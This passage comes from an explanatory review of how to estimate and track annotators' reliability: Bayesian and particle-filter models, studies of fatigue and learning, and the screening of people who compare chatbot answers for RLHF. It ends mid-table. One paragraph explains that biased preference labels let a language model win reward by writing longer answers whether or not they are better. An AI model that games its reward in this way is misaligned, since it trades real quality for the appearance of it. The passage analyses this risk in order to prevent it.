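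That zero can cause a serious error. If an annotator is estimated never to mark a complaint as praise, a single "praise" label from that person rules out the email being a complaint, however everyone else labels it. This is why the other annotators could not outvote annotator B, who had five labels and perfect estimated accuracy, in the earlier example of Dawid and Skene's method. With the Dirichlet prior, the probability is low but never zero, so other annotators can still overrule the label.

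Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2016), in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe a collection of 98,980 tweets that 1,960 workers sorted into five classes. About 30% of the workers judged only 15 tweets, and many judged fewer than three. A five-class confusion matrix has 20 free parameters, so the model's estimates for these workers come mostly from the prior.

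A project can improve on a generic prior if it has other information. In *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012) point out that the Bayesian approach can include existing knowledge of people's abilities. Venanzi and colleagues describe an extension that groups workers with similar confusion matrices, so a newcomer's estimate can draw on the records of similar workers. Their own method, BCCTime, adds the time each worker spent on each item. On entity-linking tasks, in which people match names in text to database entries, it was up to 11% more accurate than seven alternatives, including ordinary Bayesian classifier combination.

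The exact distributions are too hard to calculate, so these methods use approximations such as repeated random sampling. Kim and Ghahramani (2012) found that the approach performed well on several datasets against simpler methods such as majority voting. That supports modelling annotators, but a comparison with Dawid and Skene's method would better test whether the distributions help. Bayesian classifier combination only combines labels, so using its distributions to decide whom to ask next requires a separate selection rule.

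### When a single number is enough

A point estimate is enough to choose between two annotators with long records and clearly different results. If one has 90 right out of 100 and the other has 75, the gap between their means is almost three times the standard deviation of that gap. If they have 9 and 7 right out of 10, the second annotator still has a 16% chance of being better, so the firm should keep testing both.

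The width matters more when the firm commits a whole batch to one person. Suppose it sends 100 emails to the newcomer with a mean of 75%. The number of correct labels has an expected value of 75 and a standard deviation of about 20. For the annotator with 74 right answers out of 98, the expected value is the same but the standard deviation is only 6. The firm could send the newcomer ten emails first and check the results before deciding about the other 90.

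A rule that uses the value of a reliability estimate, as MaPAL's does, needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. Herde and colleagues tested both in their simulations on letters. A method called LIA correctly predicted whether an annotator would be right 66.9% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the simplest version of MaDL, which in effect always predicted "right". But LIA had a worse log loss (0.654 against 0.627, where lower is better), a measure that penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. A project with gold questions can run the same check on its own estimates before using them in an expected-gain calculation.

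Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that runs the same selection rule with means and with full distributions. scikit-activeml's *Advanced Active Learning with Multiple Annotators*, a current software tutorial, makes a different comparison, between majority voting and a model that learns how well each annotator performs. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) compares methods on three properties, including whether they can start with a new group of experts without any outside information about them. A direct test would be most informative with such a group, because the prior and the width of the distribution have their largest effects while records are short.

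## Letting accuracy change over time: SFilter and its successors

The Beta model adds every answer to a permanent count, which suits annotators whose reliability never changes. Suppose A is right 90% of the time for 200 emails and then, bored or tired, only 70% of the time, while B is right 80% of the time throughout. A's average would stay above 80% for about another 200 emails, and sending those to A instead of B would produce about 20 fewer correct labels. The standard deviation of A's distribution would stay near 2 percentage points, so it would not show that A's accuracy had dropped.

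The simplest remedy is to count only recent answers. *Dynamically monitoring crowd-worker's reliability with interval-valued labels* does this for labels that workers give as ranges, calculating each worker's reliability in a moving time window and then using regression to separate a trend from random error. The window's length is hard to choose. For someone who is right 80% of the time, a window of 50 labels gives a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. A window of 200 labels halves that error but takes longer to reveal a decline. An estimate from a person's last 50 labels is also the same whether the most recent label came yesterday or a year ago.

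### SFilter's random walk

Donmez and colleagues addressed this problem in 2010 with SFilter, which assumes that each annotator's accuracy takes a small random step between one query and the next:

accuracy now = previous accuracy + random step

Each step is as likely to raise an annotator's accuracy as to lower it. According to Herde and colleagues, SFilter assumes that the variance of the steps is known in advance and the same for every annotator. If the standard deviation of a step is 1 percentage point, accuracy typically changes by about 10 points over 100 steps, because steps in opposite directions partly cancel. Recent labels are therefore better evidence of current accuracy than old ones.

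With these random steps, two running counts can no longer describe the distribution exactly. SFilter uses a variant of the particle filter, which represents the distribution by a collection of guesses called particles. The more particles there are near a value, the more probable that value is. A basic particle filter works like this:

1. **Move.** Add a separate random step to each guess at the annotator's accuracy.
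2. **Reweight.** Weight each guess by the probability it gave to the latest label.
3. **Resample.** Draw a new collection of the same size, with replacement, so that guesses with high weights tend to appear several times and those with low weights tend to disappear.
4. **Choose.** Use the resulting estimates to decide whom to ask next.

Suppose there are five guesses at A's accuracy, and A's next label is wrong. If A's accuracy were 57%, the probability of a wrong label would be 0.43, so the 57% guess gets a weight of 0.43.

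| Guess | After the move | Weight after a wrong label | Share of total weight | Copies after resampling (one possible draw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 0.43 | 34% | 2 |
| 65% | 62% | 0.38 | 30% | 1 |
| 75% | 76% | 0.24 | 19% | 1 |
| 85% | 83% | 0.17 | 13% | 1 |
| 95% | 96% | 0.04 | 3% | 0 |

A's expected accuracy falls from 75% to 67%. A correct label would have raised it only to 77%, because a correct label was already the more likely outcome under the guesses. The two copies of the 57% guess will differ after the next move, when each takes its own random step.

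A real filter would normally use more than five particles, but it may not need thousands. *TurKPF* (Petuchowski and Lease, 2014) used a particle filter to estimate the quality of a piece of crowdsourced work instead of a worker's accuracy. In its simulations, going from 6 particles to 7,180 had little effect on the final result. Choosing between annotators requires more precision when their accuracies are close. Averaging 100 particles from a distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points gives a sampling error of about 0.6 points.

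The example assumes we know A's label was wrong. SFilter works without gold questions, so its evidence about A comes from the other annotators. One way to allow for their mistakes is to average over the possibilities that A was wrong and that A was right. If the other labels make A's answer 80% likely to be wrong, a guess of p for A's accuracy gets the weight 0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p, and A's expected accuracy falls only to 71%. Like any estimate based on agreement, this one would miss a misreading that all the annotators gradually pick up.

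### Why it becomes worth asking someone again

While an annotator is idle, the particles keep moving but no new labels narrow them down, so the distribution widens. Suppose annotator A is about 85% accurate and has been labelling for a long time, and each step has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The standard deviation of A's estimate is then about 6 points, and it won't shrink further because each step adds as much uncertainty as each label removes.

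If the project now stops asking B, the variance of B's estimate grows by 1 with each query. B's mean stays at 75%, and the table shows that mean plus two standard deviations.

| Queries since B's last label | Standard deviation | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 points | 88% |
| 25 | 8.2 points | 91% |
| 50 | 9.6 points | 94% |
| 100 | 12.0 points | 99% |

The upper end of A's interval is 97%, and B's upper end passes it after about 80 queries. A rule that ranks people by the upper end of their intervals, as IEThresh does, would then test B again. If the model assumed constant accuracy, B's interval would never widen.

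With steps of 1 point, A's estimate is at most as precise as an ordinary average of about 36 labels. Halving the step raises that limit to about 72 labels, but the estimate then reacts more slowly when A's work gets worse. One shared step size therefore can't suit both a steady annotator and one whose accuracy changes quickly.

### How well SFilter worked

Donmez and colleagues compared SFilter with asking every annotator about every item and taking the majority vote. SFilter predicted the true labels significantly better with a moderate number of queries, and tracked the annotators' accuracy quite well without gold questions.

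As in the tests of IEThresh, the baseline didn't estimate anyone's accuracy, so the result doesn't show that letting accuracy change helps. A more direct test would be to run the same filter with the step set to zero.

Jung, Park and Lease (2014) point out in *Predicting Next Label Quality* that the evaluation also relied on simulation. It therefore can't show whether real annotators change as SFilter assumes. Herde and colleagues call for more real datasets with labels from several people, but testing a model of change also requires knowing the order in which each person gave their labels. Jung and colleagues had to extract that order from their dataset first.

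### Giving the change a direction

Under a random walk, an annotator's expected next accuracy equals the current one, so the filter's estimates lag behind a steady trend. Suppose an annotator tires and their accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 70% over 200 emails. With steps of 1 point, the filter's estimate would be about 4 points too high by the end, while an average over all 200 labels would be 10 points too high.

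Jung and colleagues replaced the random walk with a model that can expect improvement or decline:

x now = c + φ × (previous x) + random step

P(correct) = sigmoid(x)

Each worker has their own values of c and φ. SFilter's assumption corresponds to c = 0 and φ = 1. When φ is between −1 and 1, x tends towards c / (1 − φ), which gives the worker's long-run accuracy.

For example, if c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, the long-run value of x is 1, an accuracy of 73%. A beginner who starts at x = −1 is right 27% of the time. Ignoring the random steps, the next two values of x are −0.8 and −0.62, which give accuracies of 31% and 35%. Someone who starts at x = 2, an accuracy of 88%, declines towards the same 73%. The model can represent either learning or fatigue, but it doesn't predict that a person will first improve and then tire. A negative φ represents a worker who tends to alternate between right and wrong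 answers.

Jung and colleagues tested the model on 63 crowd workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. Experts had supplied the correct answers. The workers had given an average of 163 labels each, and the model used the first ten to start predicting whether each later label would be correct. For most workers, its predictions were better than those based on running accuracy, the share of the worker's labels so far that were correct. When the model skipped cases where it put the probability of a correct label close to 50%, the accuracy of its remaining predictions rose from 65% to as much as 82%. Skipping uncertain cases did not improve the predictions based on running accuracy.

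But running accuracy is a weak baseline when annotators' accuracy changes over time, because it gives the oldest and newest labels equal weight. Accuracy over the last 20 labels would have been harder to beat, and it requires no time-series model.

A follow-up on the same collection, *Forecasting Crowd Work Quality via Multi-dimensional Features of Workers* (Jung and Lease, 2015), suggests that the time-series model alone adds little. Jung and Lease trained a logistic regression for each of 54 workers on 13 features, including the time spent on the current label, whether the topic had just changed, how many labels the worker had given, and c and φ from the earlier model.

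| Method | Correctly predicts whether the next label is right |
|---|---|
| Running accuracy | 59.9% |
| Time-series model (2014) | 62.1% |
| Regression with 13 features (2015) | 80.2% |

The time-series model gained about 2 points over running accuracy, while the regression gained 20. Jung and Lease also used the regression's predictions to choose workers, and report 29–47% higher label quality at 17–45% lower cost. However, the regression's input in the main experiments included whether each of a worker's earlier labels was correct. A project that had this information for every label would not need to buy labels. When Jung and Lease limited the number of known answers, the regression's predictions got worse but still beat the alternatives.

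These models all describe an annotator with a single accuracy that changes over time, which can hide opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity. Suppose an annotator's sensitivity rises from 60% to 80% while their specificity falls from 90% to 70%. If the classes are equally common, their overall accuracy stays at 75%, even though they have become much better at finding complaints and worse at ruling them out.

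Bayesian classifier combination gives each annotator a confusion matrix. Simpson and colleagues extended it to allow for changes in performance over time. They applied it to Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, in which volunteers judge whether objects in images could be exploding stars, and studied how groups of volunteers with similar habits change. The version with constant reliability far outperformed established ways of combining labels, but this comparison doesn't show how much the extension adds. Many volunteers had labelled only a few images, which makes it hard to distinguish a real change from chance.

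### Annotators who teach one another

The models so far track changes in annotators' accuracy, but a project can also try to cause such changes. Herde and colleagues describe a method by Fang and colleagues for annotators who learn from each other. It represents each annotator's knowledge as a set of hidden topics, such as politics or culture for documents. After choosing the most useful item, it selects the annotators with the highest and lowest estimated performance on that item to label it, so that the weaker one can learn from the stronger.

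The weaker annotator's label adds little information at first, so the project is mainly paying for training. Suppose D's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% after labelling 30 emails that A, the best annotator, also labels. The project has paid for 30 extra labels, and once D has labelled another 150 emails alone, it has 30 more correct labels than it would have without the training. But a project that always asks the best annotator would never send D those 150 emails, so the training is worthwhile only if A can't do all the work.

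Teaching can also pass A's mistakes on to D, so the project would need gold questions to tell whether D had become more accurate or only more like A.

Herde and colleagues suggest another kind of query that might teach annotators without needing a stronger colleague. The project would show an annotator an item similar to one they had labelled differently and ask whether they were sure. This could help them notice their mistakes, but it may also push them to repeat an earlier wrong answer to stay consistent.

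### Choosing by mood and fatigue

Past labels reveal fatigue only after it has caused mistakes. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) tried to anticipate fatigue with a recommender system that ranks the available annotators for each item. The ranking uses their past accuracy, current mood and fatigue, and information about the item.

The annotators were simulated, with moods and fatigue levels that varied over the working day. Mood depended partly on chronotype, a person's natural daily rhythm of sleep and alertness. Each level of fatigue worsened performance by 2% in one set of experiments and by 4% in another.

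The size of this loss can change who is the better choice. Suppose A's past accuracy is 90% and B's is 82%, but A has reached the third level of fatigue and B is rested. If each level lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, A is still better, at 84%, but if each level lowers it by 4 points, A drops to 78% and B is better.

Mortágua tested the system on five datasets: wine quality, breast cancer, survival on the Titanic, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. With the recommender, annotators made fewer errors and the classifier was less uncertain during training than with selection that ignored mood and fatigue. The classifier's accuracy and F1 score also improved, but by less.

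The simulation can show whether the recommender uses information about fatigue well and how large the effect of fatigue must be before it changes the choice of annotator, but not that real annotators lose 2% or 4% per level. Some improvement was likely because fatigue caused errors in the simulation and only the recommender took it into account.

A real project would also have to measure mood and fatigue. Asking people how they feel takes time, and they may hide their tiredness if admitting it means less paid work. Hours worked since the last break are easier to record, though people tire at different rates. Before using either measure to choose annotators, a project could place gold questions early and late in each shift and measure how much less accurate its annotators become.

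## Do annotators tire or improve? Two records of real work

In Mortágua's simulation, annotators grew more tired each time they passed a set number of labels. Real annotators may not tire in this way. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, people who worked on the same task for weeks or months stayed about as accurate as when they began. But when three students labelled tweets over ten weeks, their agreement with one another fell steeply.

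### Steady accuracy on Mechanical Turk

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations from three tasks. Workers described part of an image in a phrase, wrote questions and answers about an image, or checked whether other workers' questions and answers were right. A description or answer counted as correct if a majority of other workers judged it true, and a check counted as correct if it matched the majority. The majority agreed with the researchers' own judgments on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000 items.

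The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

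The averages moved by about one point. Individual workers moved by about three, some up and some down, and part of that is sampling error. Practice cut the time per check from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4 but did not make people noticeably more accurate.

Workers' phrases also became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of those describing images ended up writing stock sentences that would fit almost any picture. This decline would not have shown up in any reliability estimate, because their work was still correct.

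These workers were a small minority of the people who tried the tasks. Only 128 of the 2,179 question writers reached 100 tasks, although they produced 70.5% of the annotations. The figures are a good guide to the people who do most of the work, but they leave out anyone who quit early. Hata and colleagues also measured each person's progress from their first task to their last, so a slump at the end of every long evening would be spread across the whole record and the average would stay level.

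### A stricter standard made people leave

Workers' accuracy might stay steady because they aim for whatever standard gets them paid. To test this, Hata and colleagues gave 1,134 workers yes-or-no questions about image descriptions and mixed in check questions, whose answers were already known. They rejected a task if the worker's score on the last 30 check questions was below a threshold, unless the worker had answered all the check questions in that task correctly. The threshold was 96% for some workers and 70% for others. Half the workers could see their score.

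Average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and the threshold had no significant effect on it. Workers who knew that 70% was enough still averaged about 94%. The strict threshold did change who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see their score and faced the 96% threshold, 200 stopped after falling below it, while almost everyone with the 70% threshold carried on.

Not all the people who left were weak annotators. On 30 questions, a 96% threshold allows only one mistake, and someone who is right 95% of the time has a 45% chance of making two or more. The median worker in a pilot study scored 95.5%, so the threshold must have driven away many ordinary workers who had been unlucky. A project that wants to keep its good annotators should judge them on more than 30 answers.

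### Predicting from the first five tasks

Hata and colleagues then predicted each question writer's accuracy in the last tenth of their work from their average on the first five tasks. The predictions were off by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 points for guessing the overall average of 87.8% for everyone.

Each task contained 14 question–answer pairs, so the prediction from five tasks used about 70 answers. At 88% accuracy, 70 answers give a standard error of almost 4 points. Even if nobody's accuracy changed, sampling error alone would make the prediction miss by 3 to 3.5 points on average.

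Longer records show a little real change. The average of the first 200 tasks still missed by 3.0 points, while sampling error would explain less than 2. A curve that allowed for a short learning period missed by 1.4 points, but this figure makes the curve look more accurate than it is. For someone who stopped at 200 tasks, the first 200 already include the last tenth, which the curve was supposed to predict.

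The test also covered only the workers who completed at least 200 tasks, somewhat more than half of the 128 workers. A project can't know at the start who they will be. With an error of 3.4 points, a project can tell a 90% annotator from a 75% one, but not from an 87% one.

### Three students and 3,565 tweets

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label in a smaller project. Three native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, marked tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They discussed their disagreements in a training round, then labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets.

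Their kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa treats all five labels as equally likely by chance, so two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa over the whole project was 0.76, which researchers conventionally call excellent, but that figure alone doesn't show the decline.

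Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret longer runs of identical labels as a sign that the students had stopped thinking about each tweet. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear trend for two of the three students.

That may be right, but the mix of tweets also affects run length. If labels come in random order, the expected length of a run is 1 / (1 − Σp²), where each p is the share of one label. With the project's overall mix of 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, the expected length is 1.6. A batch with 5% positive, 50% negative and 45% neutral tweets would give 1.8 even if the annotators labeled every tweet carefully. A project that monitors run lengths should compare them with the expected length.

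The students' speed did not help identify the problem. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came early, while agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on.

### Near-perfect agreement within a minute

Agreement was most closely related to how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet.

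| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label the same tweet within minutes of each other have similar energy levels and similar views of borderline cases. The annotators could also have talked to each other, although the software hid their labels from one another. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, three people can label the same tweet within a minute only if they are working at the same time and within a few tweets of each other. This happened 901 times, so they must have shared many sessions.

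There is no direct evidence that they talked, but the pattern is consistent with it. Tiredness and personal standards change gradually, so they should affect agreement about equally whether labels are given half a minute or half an hour apart. Yet kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 between those two gaps and is no lower for tweets labelled up to a day apart. The 1-to-60-minute group is small, so its figure is less certain. A kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for this material, because political tweets in Setswana often use irony or indirect criticism, and negative tweets are hard to tell from neutral ones.

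The time gap also varied with the date. It averaged less than a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh. The early batches came soon after the training discussions, while the fifth coincided with the end of a university term and the seventh overlapped with end-of-semester work. The published comparison pools all the batches, so it can't separate the effect of the gap from everything else that changed. Comparing short and long gaps within a batch would be a better test.

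Some of the disagreement between days may also be ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of comparisons where their first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that everyone finish a batch within a short period, such as 48 hours, which seems sensible. They also suggest shared online sessions to bring kappa closer to 0.98. This is riskier because Dawid and Skene's method overrates annotators who influence one another.

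### Why both results can be true

The Mechanical Turk workers could stop whenever they liked, and most did. Each student had to label every tweet in all seven batches, including the batches that fell in exam season. If tired or bored people leave, the accuracy of those who remain can look steady even though the work wears people out.

The items differed too. A typical question on Mechanical Turk was whether "the zebras have stripes" correctly described part of a picture. Someone can answer that correctly while tired. Deciding whether an ironic tweet is negative or neutral takes more thought and depends on where a person draws the line between the two.

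The two studies also measured different things. Hata and colleagues measured whether each person's work was correct, while Abdulmumin and colleagues measured whether three students agreed. Suppose 30% of tweets are borderline, and all three students call them neutral until one starts calling them negative. Two of the three pairs now disagree on 30% of tweets, so average agreement falls from 100% to 80% and kappa from 1 to 0.75. Yet nobody has become less careful or, if the borderline tweets have no single right answer, less accurate.

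If lower accuracy caused the whole decline in agreement, the students' accuracy must have fallen by about 17 points. With two possible labels and independent errors, agreement of 94% means that each student is right about 97% of the time, and agreement of 68% means 80%. Such a fall is possible, but only gold questions could have confirmed it.

### Tiredness within one sitting

The best evidence on fatigue comes from breast-cancer screening, where biopsies and later diagnoses provide the true labels. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of over a million women in England. They tracked the experts' performance over up to 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more.

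The share of cancers found did not change over those 200 cases. The share of women called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, so there were fewer false alarms. The average reading time also fell, from 74 to 55 seconds. In one arm of the trial, two experts read each set of mammograms in opposite orders. Both called back fewer women as they went on, so the fall did not happen because the difficult cases came first.

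Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers became more reluctant to call women back, not better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In other settings, such a shift can lead readers to miss cancers. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, an analysis of about 3 million Norwegian readings, estimated sensitivity fell from 88.7% at the tenth case in a batch to 87.7% at the sixtieth.

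These readers set their own pace and largely chose their own breaks. Wartime radar operators did neither, and their detection of aircraft and submarines dropped after 30 to 45 minutes. So a project that lets annotators choose when to rest probably has less reason to model fatigue than one that doesn't. A single accuracy figure would show only an improvement in the English readers, not their shift.

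### Learning from practice and feedback

Practice alone seems to improve speed and confidence more than agreement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for 20 techniques of social influence in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. The time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, and average confidence rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose only from 0.319 to 0.327. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among psychologists and communication experts and stayed about the same among everyone else.

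A language model given 30 of the later labels as examples also did slightly better than one given the earlier labels, scoring 0.536 against 0.521 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. But those answers came from the same people's work between the two rounds, so the later labels may have matched them better because the annotators had developed shared habits.

Feedback from an expert has clearer effects. Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the Annotators*, studied a project in which people looked for 22 persuasion techniques in memes. An expert checked 100 memes a week and discussed the mistakes with the team. Errors were significantly rarer in weeks 2 to 13 than in week 1, before any feedback. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. But incorrect labels tended to spike and then drop quickly after a feedback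 session, which suggests the feedback helped. Annotators still often missed techniques altogether.

Agreement among annotators would have been a poor measure of this progress, because Bassi and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well annotators agreed with each other and how well they agreed with the expert.

Better instructions can matter more than practice or fatigue. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly gave 307 people clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard for labelling images. Accuracy was 14% higher with clear rules than with the vague standard, while a bonus for accurate work raised it by 3%. If everyone's accuracy changes in the same week, a project should check whether its guidelines have changed before concluding that annotators are tired.

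### Changes that only look like fatigue

A project's average quality can fall without any annotator getting worse, if those who join later do worse work. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in interviews, annotators recruited later passed fewer quality checks and took longer. The researchers didn't know why, and in later rounds they recruited everyone at once.

The order of items can also change labels. One annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. That is one person's impression, but *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports measured effects of how questions are presented. Annotators marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when questions about hate speech and offensive language shared a screen, and 33.8% in one version that asked them in sequence.

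Standards can also jump between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged passages from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. One annotator labelled two batches on different days, and the share of passages marked annoying in one group of papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The share was flat within each batch. Both annotators also labelled 80 passages a second time without being told they were repeats. One kept the original label 61 times and the other 67 times.

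### A sensible default, and what to record

For clear-cut items and annotators who can stop when they like, a model should assume that each person's reliability is constant after a short learning period. The data on the 128 question writers support this. Half of them wrote at least 3,000 question–answer pairs, and the average change in accuracy was about 3 points. A random walk with steps of about 0.07 points per label would produce a change of that size, so the 1-point steps in the earlier SFilter example would be far too large for these workers.

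This also makes an initial trial more worthwhile. A project can test each annotator on 70 or more questions with known answers, send most of the work to the best annotators, and continue to do a few checks. Zheng and colleagues' method of choosing a fixed group is reasonable under these conditions.

When items are ambiguous or quotas are fixed, the Setswana record and the jump between batches suggest that reliability is at least as likely to change suddenly as gradually. A model could allow only small changes in reliability within a batch, and increase its uncertainty about every annotator at each new batch, change of guidelines or long absence. A few gold questions at those points would then show whose reliability had changed.

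To find out which assumption fits, a project needs more than the labels.

| What to record | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| The time of every label | Tiredness within a sitting from change over weeks |
| The order in which each person saw the items | Order effects from difficult items |
| Answers to gold questions throughout the project | Falling accuracy from falling agreement |
| Answers to hidden repeats | Shifting standards from ordinary inconsistency |
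| Who worked together | Independent agreement from conferring |
| When people joined and left | Change in individuals from change in the group |
| The version of the guidelines | Tiredness from new instructions |

Giving half the annotators each batch in reverse order, as in the English screening trial, adds no work and prevents a cluster of hard items from looking like fatigue. Detecting a fall in one person's accuracy from 90% to 80% takes about 100 gold questions before and 100 after, and a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 350 each time. Few projects can ask every annotator that many, but 20 people answering 20 gold questions in each period would show whether the group as a whole is getting worse.

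## Checking the people who compare chatbot answers

Most of the methods so far assume that every item has a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet. When annotators compare chatbot answers, there is often no right choice, which makes it harder to tell a careless annotator from one with different tastes.

### How comparisons train a language model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used people's choices to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team began with a language model that had already learned from example answers, and then took three steps:

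1. **Collect comparisons.** Annotators ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gave between 6 and 36 preference comparisons, which are judgments about which of two outputs is better.
2. **Train a reward model.** This second model gives each answer a score. Training adjusts the scores so that preferred answers get higher ones.
3. **Train the language model.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

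The reward model links scores to choices with this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

If 90% of the labels favour A, the two scores should differ by 2.2.

Random errors do less harm here than consistent ones. If annotators choose at random on a fifth of comparisons, A gets 82% of the labels and the difference in scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but A still ranks first. If a fifth of the annotators instead always choose the longer answer, the longer of two equally good answers gets 60% of the labels, so the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher. The language model can then get a higher score by writing longer answers, whether or not they are better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of this kind of training, warned that it gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

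### Choosing annotators at hiring

OpenAI tried to find suitable annotators before the work began. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using four tests.

| Test | Informal cut-off |
|---|---|
| Flag sensitive text, such as violent or political content | 75% agreement with the researchers |
| Rank several answers by quality | 75% agreement with the researchers |
| Write answers to sensitive prompts | average grade of 6 out of 7 |
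| State which topics or cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about | none |

The researchers made the final choice of annotators subjectively. The annotators they hired agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the tests, agreed on 77.3%.

So the screening did not produce a group with higher agreement. It may still have succeeded, because its main aim was to find people who would recognise sensitive content. Higher agreement could also come from a shared habit, such as preferring longer answers. A better test would be to train a separate reward model on each group's labels and compare the resulting chatbots.

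The 75% cut-off was also high compared with how often experts agree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project in which people compared summaries, researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. On a test of 50 comparisons, a candidate whose long-run agreement rate was 73% would have less than a 40% chance of reaching 75%. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Many of their disagreements may therefore have arisen because one person missed something, although some people may have given way without being convinced.

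The choice of annotators affects what a reward model learns, though the effect was modest in one experiment. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of the preferences of the group left out.

A hiring test can't show whether someone is still careful three months later. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies usually have an expert inspect a sample of each annotator's work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models, had both people and language models label comparisons. The language models followed almost the same written guideline as the people and received up to eight labelled examples.

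### A model of careful choices and coin flips

Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator either judges a comparison carefully or flips a coin. The probability of judging carefully is η (eta), and it is the same for every comparison. If p is the share of people who would prefer answer A, then

P(annotator chooses A) = η × p + (1 − η) × ½

A careful annotator is treated here as a random draw from the population, so someone who chooses the less popular answer may still be careful.

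Carelessness is almost impossible to detect on comparisons where people are closely divided. If 90% of people prefer answer A, an annotator who is always careful chooses it 90% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons and guesses at random on the rest chooses it 82% of the time. If only 55% of people prefer A, the figures are 55% and 54%.

The model describes tired or lazy annotators better than confused ones, because it does not account for someone who reads every answer closely but misunderstands what "helpful" means. It also assumes that people are equally likely to be careless on easy and hard comparisons.

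### An expert's opinion or a hidden repeat

One way to estimate an annotator's η is to have an expert judge some of the same comparisons and count how often they agree. If 70% of people prefer A, and the annotator and the expert are both typical of the population, they agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, even if both are careful. An annotator who answered at random would agree with the expert 50% of the time, only 8 percentage points less.

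In general, the probability of agreement is

½ + ½ × η × c

where c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), and q is the probability that the expert prefers A. When tastes are divided, p and q are close to ½, so c is small and η has little effect on the agreement rate.

The alternative that Liu and colleagues propose is to test each annotator's self-consistency with hidden repeats. The expected rate of matching answers is

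½ + ½ × η × (1 − δ)

where δ (delta) allows for careful people who change their minds. Differences in taste between people don't affect this rate, because each person is compared only with themselves.

The table applies these formulas to an annotator who is always careful and one who is careful 80% of the time. The last column gives about how many checked labels are needed to tell them apart, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

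| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, people split 70 to 30 | 58% | 56% | 10,300 |
| Expert, people split 90 to 10 | 82% | 76% | 440 |
| Expert, people split 99 to 1 | 98% | 88% | 65 |
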